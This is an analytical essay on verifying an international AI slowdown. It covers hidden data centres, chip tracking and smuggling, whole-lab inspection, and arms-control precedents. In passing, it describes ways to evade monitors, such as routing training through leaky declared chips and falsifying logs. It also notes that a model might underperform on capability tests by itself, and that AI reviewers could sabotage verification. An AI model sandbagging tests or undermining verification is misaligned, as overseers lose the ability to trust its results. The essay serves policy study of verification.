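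It is much harder to say how soon anyone would find a hidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate only sizes, and MIRI gives a likelihood but no date. The closest real cases involve smugglers. The Singaporean company Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks. According to the official timeline in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the US Department of Commerce noticed suspicious activity in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the official statement announces no charges against Megaspeed.

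In this case, suspicion arose fairly early, but proof is taking much longer. An agreement that gave inspectors a right of entry should shorten the time from suspicion to proof. It might not make suspicion arise any sooner, because a government can keep a secret better than a trading company that has to find customers.

### New chips are easier to track than old ones

Hidden sites need AI chips, which very few companies can make. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten add that TSMC also dominates the packaging step, which joins processors to memory. They list SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the makers of high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML as the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors could follow each chip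 from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared site. If that failed, the parties could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres. Distributed training gives them a further reason, because if many modest data centres can act as one, a search only for huge buildings would miss them.

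However, tracking does not cover chips that left the factory before it began, and China's stock shows how large this gap could be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which is the 1.12 million H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. Foreign companies sold more than 460,000 of them legally, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and much of the rest came from the Chinese company Huawei.

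The 1.12 million figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly as much computing power as the American AI company xAI had at the time. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000, and Epoch had to guess the rest. It assumed that investigators and journalists detect between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling, with a middle estimate of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (September 2026) later found that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia.

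The Chinese government may know about chips smuggled into the country. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* notes that Chinese law does not forbid local vendors to sell such chips, and that universities buy them on the public record. The government could declare these chips, but American inspectors would have no reliable sales record to check the declaration against, so smuggled chips are the easiest to leave out. Inspectors could also be corrupt, since prosecutors in the smuggling cases have accused some of the people who were supposed to check the servers of conspiring with the smugglers.

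Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which US law generally allows. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A count of chips inside China would miss these, but the owner of the building that houses them can tell inspectors who uses them. An agreement would need the cooperation of Japan, Malaysia and other host countries to get this information.

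China's own factories weaken the limit on new chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. This is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Memory is the main bottleneck, and if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its share could stay around 1 percent through 2028.

Such figures are less reassuring to an inspector than to Americans who worry about losing a race. If Huawei diverted a twentieth of its 2026 output to a hidden site, the site would have 44,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the size that satellites reliably detect. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count chips inside Chinese factories, and they would first need a complete list of those factories. Huawei is adding two dedicated plants whose ownership is unclear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in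 AI chip revenue this year*.

The difference between old and new chips also counts against the sceptics' advice to wait. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world owned at the end of 2025. Each year without tracking adds many more chips that someone will later have to find. If governments wait for better devices at declared sites without tracking chips in the meantime, more chips could be at undeclared sites by the time the devices are ready.

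### How a small hidden share could do the work of a large one

So far, this section has assumed that a hidden project can use only its hidden chips. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* explains how declared chips might perform most of the project's computation.

The reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to succeed more often. Generating the attempts is inference and takes most of the computation, while only the adjustment is training in the narrow sense. Clymer imagines a developer that generates attempts on the 95 percent of its chips that inspectors monitor and calculates the adjustments on a hidden 5 percent. This split might barely hinder the developer. Several papers have found that most attempts teach a model almost nothing, so training on the most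 informative 5 percent works about as well as training on all of them.

It would also be hard to know whether China had moved 5 percent of its computing power to secret sites. Clymer writes that intelligence agencies have historically counted hidden military assets, such as tanks and warheads, with a median error of 15 percent, though chips are probably easier to count than missiles.

A twentieth of China's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, including Epoch's middle estimate for smuggled chips, is about 90,000 H100-equivalents. This is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say monitors cannot rule out. A twentieth of the American stock would be about 750,000. That is far more than anyone thinks would be easy to hide, but Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for proof that the United States was not hiding them.

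The trick works only if the monitoring at declared sites leaks, because the hidden site has to exchange information with the declared chips while they do undeclared work. Clymer thinks current prototypes leave enough room for this. Any one of three improvements would probably prevent it, given today's algorithms:

- Inspectors account for more than 95 percent of the computation at declared sites.
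- Inspectors have the chips' memory wiped every few minutes.
- Inspectors re-run outputs so exactly that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry anything undeclared, compared with about 1 percent in current prototypes.

The figure is 95 percent because if a cheater can misuse at most 5 percent of the declared computing power, the declared chips add no more than the hidden sites already have. Clymer knew of no working demonstration of any of the three when writing the post, but according to a later note, re-running and memory checks are "probably workable", even at short notice.

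This complicates Koopmanschap and Barten's division, because preventing escape and detecting hidden capacity depend on each other. In Clymer's example, leaky monitoring of declared sites could let a hidden project use up to twenty times as much computing power as it has hidden. Better taps can therefore make a secret data centre much less useful, even though they cannot find it.

### Why the amount to hide keeps falling

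Researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same ability out of less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year, then

computation needed after *t* years = computation needed today ÷ *g*^*t*

Suppose that training a dangerous model in an acceptable time takes 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that this requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year (an illustrative rate). After two years, a project would need about 11,000, which is close to the limit of what satellites can detect. After four years, it would need about 1,200, and its site could be mistaken for a supermarket. If the requirement only halved each year, the project would still need about 6,000 after four years.

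A fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering the models that worried the negotiators, so the parties have to keep lowering it. Each time they do, monitors must search for smaller sites. More efficient chips and better distributed training add to the problem. Scher and Thiergart count progress in algorithms and in distributed training among the core difficulties of verification.

The parties could try to slow this decline by restricting research as well as training. Koopmanschap and Barten raise the idea but do not estimate how much time it would gain. Counting chips is a poor way to enforce limits on research because developers might make rapid progress by training thousands of small models in parallel, as Clymer notes. AI systems that do research could speed up the decline considerably. Clymer expects the three improvements to hold for at least a year under ordinary conditions, but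 writes that "all bets are off" if an agreement begins when AI is already inventing new algorithms quickly.

How much a hidden project matters also depends on how strictly the slowdown limits the declared laboratories. Under a mild limit, those laboratories keep improving with far more chips, and a hidden project has to overtake them before it gains anything. If they pause completely, a project with a twentieth of the chips can pull ahead just by continuing, although how quickly is uncertain. The parties to a stricter slowdown therefore need to know more about undeclared chips.

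## Could human inspectors check a slowdown with today's tools?

Choussat and Khoja propose "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would each send inspectors into the other's frontier AI companies to watch the work and read the records. This is a more direct way to learn what a laboratory is working on than counting chips or metering data centres.

### What the inspectors could see and do

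The inspectors would work alongside staff in the offices and data centres. They could examine the hardware, ask employees what they were doing, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were running. Their access to the company's systems would be read-only. Choussat and Khoja compare it to what a chief information security officer can see. An inspector could find out that a training run had started but could not stop it, alter it or launch another.

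Little of this needs new equipment. Choussat and Khoja write that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and log experiments to track how people use the chips. A company could give the inspectors permission to read these records. AI agents could help review them, either the company's own agents or outside ones that the inspectors trust.

The monitoring devices described earlier are complicated mainly because they have to prove one fact about a computation while hiding everything else. Whole-lab inspection drops the secrecy requirement, so inspectors can read the code themselves and don't need a sealed room full of computers to check it for them. They trust people, records and physical access instead of tamper-proof hardware. The host has to reveal its secrets, and whether any government would agree to that is a separate question.

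Choussat and Khoja don't say how many inspectors a laboratory would need, who would choose them, or what would happen if the host disputed their findings. Settling these arrangements can take longer than developing the technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and interview staff, had no model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Two frightened governments might move much faster, but they would be starting without an inspectorate.

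### Checking limits on research and post-training

A ban on autonomous AI research would forbid AI systems from designing better AI systems with little human involvement. Choussat and Khoja propose that inspectors check compliance by sorting a company's computing jobs by size and, starting with the largest, finding out whether each one serves research into more capable models. Inspectors could also enforce simpler rules that limit how long an AI agent may work unsupervised and ban AI systems from starting training runs or approving releases, and they could monitor how much computing power the company devotes to running models for its own use. The simpler rules are easier to check because they depend on facts such as whether an agent started a training run, rather than on the purpose of an experiment, which people can dispute at length.

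Post-training follows a model's first and most general stage of training, and is used to sharpen particular skills or change the model's behaviour. Choussat and Khoja suggest two ways to limit it. Inspectors could measure how much more capable or efficient a model has become, and forbid its release if the gain is too large. They could also check which skills the training material teaches, and allow only approved ones, such as resistance to manipulation, medicine or formally verified code.

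The first method depends on tests that a host can cheat. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could make a model underperform on purpose, and that a model might do so by itself. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper, published in March 2026, adds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Inspectors can avoid both problems by looking at the training material, provided that they see all of it.

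### Robust against whom?

Choussat and Khoja call whole-lab inspection robust, and it probably would be against a company acting alone. To hide a large training run from inspectors in the same building, a manager would need many colleagues to stay silent and would have to keep the job out of the scheduling system, the code repository and the message channels, because any one person or record might reveal it.

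The sceptics, however, were worried about governments. Choussat and Khoja argue that inspection could also work between rival countries, not just at home, because both countries would want the deal, secrets leak anyway, and an audit of chip suppliers would expose hidden projects. They don't ask whether a company is still easy to inspect when its own government has ordered it to deceive the inspectors.

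Such a government could have the company keep false records, since the inspectors read logs that the company's own systems produce. Read-only access stops inspectors from changing the logs, but the host can still change them. Choussat and Khoja do not address this. The omission is awkward because they take seriously the danger that China would fake workloads to fool a monitoring device, and editing a log is easier than attacking a chip.

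False records have to agree with one another, though. A forbidden job uses electricity, occupies chips that colleagues wanted, leaves files in storage and comes up in conversation. Inspectors who stay for months learn what an ordinary week looks like. The host can reassure them by making forgery harder. If it gives them a hash of each day's logs, the short digital fingerprint described earlier, it would have to falsify the logs that same day, before it knew what the inspectors would ask.

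Staff are another weak point, since a government can assign secret work to a small, loyal team and threaten the families of anyone else who finds out. Choussat and Khoja say inspectors could question employees but don't discuss what would make them answer truthfully.

AI agents can produce far more code and text than people can read. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory's agents write 10 million lines of code a day and 100 inspectors each read 2,000 lines carefully, or 2 percent of the total. The inspectors would soon notice a forbidden practice that ran through a tenth of the code, but they would have a 98 percent chance of missing a single forbidden file. To address this, Choussat and Khoja would have AI systems do the first reading and would limit how long agents may work alone, which reduces the amount to read.

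The AI readers then need checking too. If the company supplies them, its government may have tampered with them. If the inspectors bring their own, the host will worry about what else the AI might learn. As War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues, better AI analysis makes detection more likely and also lets an inspector infer more about unrelated matters.

To detect projects outside the inspected companies, Choussat and Khoja rely on counting chips, with satellite images and electricity records as a precaution. Their plan therefore has all the limits of those methods. Their inspectors would work in AI companies, so they would not inspect a government's own secret laboratory.

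### Access as a substitute for technology

Scher and Thiergart had already worked out much of the reasoning behind whole-lab inspection in November 2024. They assume a demanding opponent, a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they want verification to make a forbidden training run take at least a hundred times as long. Most of the technology they survey was years from ready. But they found that greater access could often stand in for it, as these examples show:

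| Task | With inspectors | With devices |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where declared chips are | Count them, check random samples and install cameras: possible almost at once | Chips report their own location by timing signals to distant servers: at least two years |
| Making sure that a safety test is run on the right model | Watch the test alongside the company's researchers: under a year | Secure chips compare the fingerprints of the tested model and the one in use: one to four years |
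| Reviewing secret material | Read it | An AI system reads it and reports only a verdict: one to four years |

In March 2026, sixteen months after Scher and Thiergart made these estimates, MIRI wrote that chip security was still not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from stealing the key and faking the location. That gives some support to Choussat and Khoja's advice not to wait for devices.

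The estimates in the middle column cover how soon governments could start using the methods, not how well the methods would work against a determined liar. For example, Scher and Thiergart rate interviews as feasible within a year, but want them held in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety. Interviews in the company's boardroom would be quicker to arrange but much less useful.

Physical access can also simplify what inspectors have to understand. One idea Scher and Thiergart favour is to limit the data flowing into and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still exchange text with users, but not the much larger volumes of data needed to train a big model together with other groups. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing any code. The limit would not fully restrict post-training, because a model practising tasks by reinforcement learning produces mostly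 text, and Clymer's example of a small hidden site depends on that kind of work.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a blunter rule for chips that cannot be monitored. If the agreement's technical body decides that current methods cannot show what some chips are doing, the owner must turn them off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off. A person can check that with very little equipment. The rule is expensive for the host, but it allows the agreement to work despite gaps in monitoring technology, at least for declared chips.

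### Why the Oxford study is less optimistic about today

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), conclude that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. At first sight this supports Choussat and Khoja. But the study covers several kinds of agreement, and those that countries could verify today are mostly not slowdowns:

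| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

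A slowdown belongs in the fourth row. Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a sturdier system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense work.

These estimates are based on the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many small data centres with almost no loss, that better algorithms may quickly make a given number of chips much more powerful, and that a future treaty might have to cover in detail even the secret work for which armies and intelligence agencies use AI. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work under easier conditions.

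Their main scheme works as follows:

1. The host's chips, or special equipment on its network, produce fingerprints of the data, code and models in each computation.
2. The host later takes the originals to a neutral data centre, probably in a third country, which both sides have inspected and continue to watch.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints and test whether the work obeyed the rules.
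4. Both governments learn the result and nothing else.

It resembles the MIRI design described earlier, except that the checking takes place on neutral ground instead of in a sealed room at the host's site. Harack and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows whether the two sides could build a neutral data centre that is secure enough.

They give human inspectors a smaller part than Choussat and Khoja do. Inspectors are good at checking hardware, since a person walking through a data centre can see the layout, machines and cables while learning hardly anything secret. Inspectors could approve a site at the start, return after repairs and make random visits. But there are millions of AI chips, too many for people to inspect repeatedly in detail.

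It is harder to check what people know than what a building contains. Even a host that shows its visitors a great deal may be unable to prove that it has shown them everything. Harack and colleagues therefore think that personnel-based checks are a poor choice as the only way to verify a high-stakes agreement, but useful alongside other methods, partly because governments can set them up comparatively quickly.

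The two proposals treat secrets very differently. When an automated test gives an unclear answer, Harack and colleagues would allow a human assessor to examine selected material inside the neutral data centre and report a single yes or no. Because the assessor's memory can't be erased, they might then have to stay away from governments and AI companies for years or, in the most sensitive cases, live in isolation. Choussat and Khoja, by contrast, would let a rival's inspectors read the company's messages every day.

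This difference explains some of the disagreement about timing. Harack and colleagues allow that near-term methods might work for less sensitive uses such as civilian AI. Two governments that covered only commercial laboratories and accepted the leaks could begin sooner than the fourth row of the table suggests. But a state that gives up secrecy can still deceive the inspectors it admits, and the Oxford study gives reasons for doubt on this point that Choussat and Khoja do not address.

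### Can anyone check research itself?

Better algorithms slowly undo a limit on training runs, so an agreement may have to restrict research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods governments might use to verify a ban on some of that research: 8 for finding secret projects, 12 for watching declared organisations, 5 for checking what declared chips are doing, and 3 for keeping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading.

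Small experiments are almost impossible to find, since monitors cannot rule out even hidden sites of 10,000 chips. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new algorithms in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, and finding out which ones still work takes far more chips, which are easier to notice.

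AI progress also depends on skilled people. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands can advance frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to monitor. Making the research a crime would deter investors and most researchers, and Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. It also seems more relevant to companies and academics than to a government programme, whose staff would be breaking the agreement on official orders.

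Several of Scher's methods for declared organisations would fit into whole-lab inspection. Full-time auditors would work in the laboratories, much as American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems would screen all research code and report only suspected violations. Companies would register research plans in advance and keep records for inspectors to request. Five or more employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was going on. Scher considers this last method cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

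For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated review to human readers. Inspectors would then also have to make sure that the review happens every time it should, and that the reviewing AI is competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the verification.

The paper's most promising idea for a slowdown is to look for the results of secret research instead of the research itself. Someone who discovers a better training method on a few hidden chips still needs a large cluster to get the full benefit, and monitors are likely to know about the largest clusters. If inspectors review the code of every big training run and find an undeclared method, they have evidence of secret research. The review would miss a project that used hidden chips for both its research and its training runs.

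Secret data centres are therefore the hardest problem in Scher's account too, and automation makes it worse by removing human witnesses. Once AI systems can do the work, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher expects the balance to shift substantially within several years and is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. This is a problem for whole-lab inspection, which relies on watching people who are becoming less necessary to the work.

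### A suspected post-training run

Suppose American inspectors work at a Chinese laboratory (the case would be the same with the countries reversed). The agreement allows post-training for safety and medicine but forbids post-training that improves a model's coding. In June the inspectors notice that the laboratory's internal model can finish programming tasks it failed in April, and there is no record of a training run that would explain the improvement.

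The improvement is a reason to investigate, but it proves nothing yet. The laboratory might say its engineers wrote better instructions for the model or gave it more time to think. To test the first explanation, the inspectors could ask to see the April model attempt the same tasks with the new instructions. They aren't allowed to run anything themselves, so they would have to watch an employee do it and make sure the model being run was the April one.

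The inspectors could then look for missing computing time. A laboratory with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A post-training run on 2,000 chips for three weeks would take about 1 million, or just under 3 percent. Repairs, crashed jobs and idle machines could plausibly account for as much, so the total alone would not show whether a hidden run had taken place. Logs for each group of chips would be more useful. If 2,000 chips were all logged as idle for the same three weeks while drawing full power, the laboratory would need to explain why.

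The other records might show what the run was for. Inspectors would search the code for new training tasks, the storage system for intermediate copies of the model, and the messages for discussion of the results. If the laboratory had given inspectors daily fingerprints of its logs since the spring, it could not now delete the entries for May without their noticing.

The strongest evidence would come from checking the model itself against a record of its training. Harack and colleagues describe a training transcript, a full record of the data, settings and intermediate versions that produced a model. With enough computing power, someone could repeat parts of the training and see whether they lead to the model the laboratory is using. If the declared training does not produce that model, the laboratory has left something out. Small hardware irregularities can make it difficult to repeat the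 training exactly, and inspectors with read-only access would again need the host's cooperation or a neutral data centre.

A company that had broken the rules without its government's knowledge would struggle to pass these checks, but it would have a better chance with the government's help. Officials could transfer the engineers who did the run and prepare the others for their interviews. They could declare part of the storage system a military secret, or blame a failed disk for the missing logs. Each excuse would make the inspectors more suspicious, but they still wouldn't know what had happened. Under the MIRI draft's rule, they could at least ask for the chips involved to stay off until someone accounted for them.

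The government could hide the run even better by keeping it out of the laboratory. It could copy the model to its own site, post-train it there on a few thousand undeclared chips, and never bring the improved version back. Inspectors would then find no surprising test results in June and no missing chip-hours, and the laboratory's logs could be accurate.

Inspectors would have had their best chance earlier, when the model left the building. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping every copy of a controlled model in a few secured places, which inspectors can guard much more easily than they can search a country. That would not help with copies the government made before the agreement began, or with models that developers had already published for anyone to download.

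## Would governments let the inspectors in?

Whole-lab inspection requires a government to open its leading AI companies to a rival's inspectors. According to premise 1 of the sceptics' argument, neither the United States nor China would do this, because both will accept only monitoring that protects their secrets. The best evidence for or against this prediction comes from the arms agreements that other rivals signed or refused.

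### Why access that reassures one side can endanger the other

Two rivals could both save money by agreeing not to run an arms race, yet they seldom agree. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries refuse to let inspectors go anywhere at any time because inspectors who can check a military base for forbidden weapons can also learn how to attack it. They find the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a country could remove that fear by allowing such inspections.

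In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Let τ be the chance that monitoring exposes a violation. To raise τ, the first state has to open up further, which also gives away more of its other secrets. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ highest τ that is safe for the inspected state

Above the upper limit, inspectors would learn so much that their own government would gain more by attacking, or by building up its forces, than by keeping the agreement. Suppose American officials need a 70 percent chance of catching a violation, but Chinese officials think that giving inspectors enough access for more than a 50 percent chance would leave China dangerously exposed. No inspection scheme could satisfy both governments. If a better inspection method raised the safe level to 80 percent, any scheme with a 70 to 80 percent chance of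 catching a violation would satisfy both.

The lower limit rises if a state could arm quickly, if a successful violation would greatly shift the balance of power, or if the forbidden activity looks like ordinary civilian work. The upper limit falls if the inspected site holds other secrets, or if the state is generally secretive. If inspections exposed no other secrets, the two states in the model could always reach an agreement without perfect monitoring, however strong the temptation to cheat.

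Coe and Vaynman's model fits an AI slowdown imperfectly because it treats arming as a cost that both sides would like to avoid, whereas AI companies earn money from better systems. One of their footnotes gives a closer parallel. Between the world wars, the great powers could have made mechanised armies easier to limit by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, but they would also have lost the vehicles' civilian value. The model does not cover deals that sacrifice civilian benefits in this way, so even perfectly safe inspections might not make a slowdown attractive.

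### What earlier governments were afraid of

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

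American leaders took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 they invaded. Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and avoided the war, if the inspections had not threatened the regime. That is hard to prove, especially because Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended. There is much firmer evidence that Saddam saw the inspectors as a threat to his own safety.

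Between the world wars, Britain worried that inspectors would discover how weak it was. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it if it found out. The great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without anyone's permission, but never agreed to limit armies and air forces.

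American negotiators faced the same problem in the early 1980s, when they proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile facilities. After considering what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories, they concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. Their later plan covered a single missile factory, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had decided that their generals were mostly protecting their own bureaucracy from embarrassment. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty still included highly intrusive inspections.

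Premise 1 is too strong as a general rule, because rivals have sometimes admitted each other's inspectors and accepted some loss of secrecy. Whether they would do so for AI depends largely on what else the inspectors would see.

### How an AI data centre compares with a missile silo

In War on the Rocks, Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, borrows two scales from Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used.

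| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Mixed in with many other activities? | What governments agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in fixed silos | Yes | No | Limits that satellites could check |
| Large warships between the wars | Yes | Yes | Limits without inspections |
| Nuclear reactors and enrichment plants | No | No | Inspections of civilian plants |
| Biotechnology | No | Yes | A ban on weapons, with no standing inspection regime |

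A large AI data centre is as easy to spot as a missile silo, but it is much harder to tell what it is being used for. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that computations leave no physical traces, so an inspector who examines a chip cannot tell what it did last week. Telling military from civilian use would also not be enough to enforce a slowdown, because most of the work it forbids would be civilian.

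Data centres are also hard to inspect because they integrate civilian and military work. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checked the size of a training run might also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

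This makes AI data centres most similar to biotechnology, which is a discouraging precedent. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The negotiators also disagreed about biodefence and export controls, and the protocol failed.

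But governments can partly change where data centres fall on the two scales. They could build new ones away from sensitive military installations, so that inspections would reveal less about them. The taps and meters described earlier would make forbidden work easier to recognise. A country that expected to sign an agreement in five years could start separating its military and civilian computing now.

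Choussat and Khoja end their article by saying that a slowdown needs only "shared risks serious enough to demand one". The history of arms control gives this limited support. AMC Insights (2026) scored treaties by the intensity of their verification and gave 58.69 to START I, a US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms, but only 18.82 to the Biological Weapons Convention. It concluded that political conditions explained the outlying treaties better than the danger of the weapons did. A frightening AI accident might persuade the two governments to negotiate without making either willing to open its laboratories to inspectors.

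### How the demand for proof can feed on itself

Daley considers a milder agreement than a slowdown. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it, but they could make the runs as large as they liked. Even this, he argues, could set off a loop:

1. The inspected government fears spying, so it restricts what the inspectors can see.
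2. With less information, the inspectors are less sure that it is keeping the agreement.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the inspectors' own country point to this doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more access, which makes the inspected government more afraid of spying.

Suppose the inspectors ask for hourly records of chip use. These would show the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and someone who compared them with satellite images, power use and job advertisements might work out when its next model was due. The host government therefore offers monthly totals instead. But a monthly total could hide a short, forbidden training run, so politicians on the other side insist on site visits, which raise the same concern about spying.

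Better AI speeds up the loop, because it helps inspectors extract secrets from data that looked harmless when the host handed it over. The host has to consider what future systems might infer from records the inspectors have kept for years. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can leave less room for agreement.

He does not estimate how strong each link in the loop is, and the INF negotiations suggest the loop can run the other way. American officials asked for less access once they realised Soviet inspectors would have the same rights. A reciprocal agreement gives each government a reason not to demand too much. This does less to restrain politicians who want the talks to fail, since they lose nothing by demanding access their own country could never grant in return.

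### Can monitoring filter out everything else?

Daley's remedy is a design rule he calls filterability. The monitoring should separate the fact that inspectors need from everything else they might learn, because a promise to ignore the rest is not enough. The inspected side should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

The rule builds on demonstrable control, an idea Vaynman introduced in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). Human inspectors offer little of it. The host can decide which rooms they enter and how long they stay, but it can't stop them from looking around or remembering what they see, even if it confiscates their notes. A fixed camera is better, because the two sides can agree on its resolution and field of view. Hosts have good reason to care, since American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which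 both sides quietly tolerated.

Vaynman expected AI to be a poor tool for inspections on this measure. The host cannot easily tell what an AI system has inferred from the data, and an inspecting government that explained how its system worked might reveal its own technology. In newer designs, the AI inspector reports a one-word verdict and the host then wipes its memory, which is meant to solve the first problem. This does less to protect the inspecting government's technology, because the host will want to examine any system that reads its code.

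Whole-lab inspection hardly limits what inspectors learn, because they read a company's messages and remember them. The INF sensor did limit what inspectors learned, but it had an easier task because a missile has a fixed size and shape, whereas inspectors of an AI laboratory may have to judge what a computation was for.

Daley wants a technical body to test how much each monitoring method reveals, including when someone asks many questions and combines the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he concedes that it "remains conjecture" whether anyone could do this for frontier computing against a state. No filter can limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. He expects his remedy only to slow the loop.

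Another way to protect secrets is to use a neutral body that sees everything and reports only whether each side is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off altogether if both governments trust the body and neither infiltrates it. The United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection team in Iraq.

If governments insist on filtered monitoring, the sceptics are right that governments would have to wait for it. Choussat and Khoja's plan can start sooner only if unfiltered access does governments less harm than they fear.

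### Do the secrets leak anyway?

Choussat and Khoja say that inspectors would learn little that spies could not, because AI secrets already leak. AI researchers change employers, publish papers and post their breakthroughs on the company's internal chat. Foreign governments can bribe or threaten employees, hack into networks and tamper with equipment before it is delivered. A country that raced ahead would therefore soon lose its secrets to its rival.

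The reasoning is sound in principle, because what matters is how much inspectors would learn that the rival doesn't already know. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* applies the same logic to satellites, arguing that a visit by inspectors no longer gives away a military base's location once commercial images show it. But Choussat and Khoja name no actual theft from an AI company. They show that secrets are hard to protect, but not that rivals already have them. Spies work slowly, bring back fragments and sometimes get caught, whereas an inspector with a login could read the whole record every day.

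The argument works best for research ideas, because an idea may fit into a sentence, and an employee who leaves for another company takes it with them.

It works less well for model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model. Nobody can memorize them, and a company can keep them on a few well-guarded machines. Choussat and Khoja ask for access to messages, code, logs and hardware but do not mention weights, so an agreement could put them off limits. Even so, inspectors with desks in the building and accounts on the network would give an intelligence service a good starting point for stealing them. A theft would damage the agreement as well as the company, because the thief could keep training the model at a hidden site.

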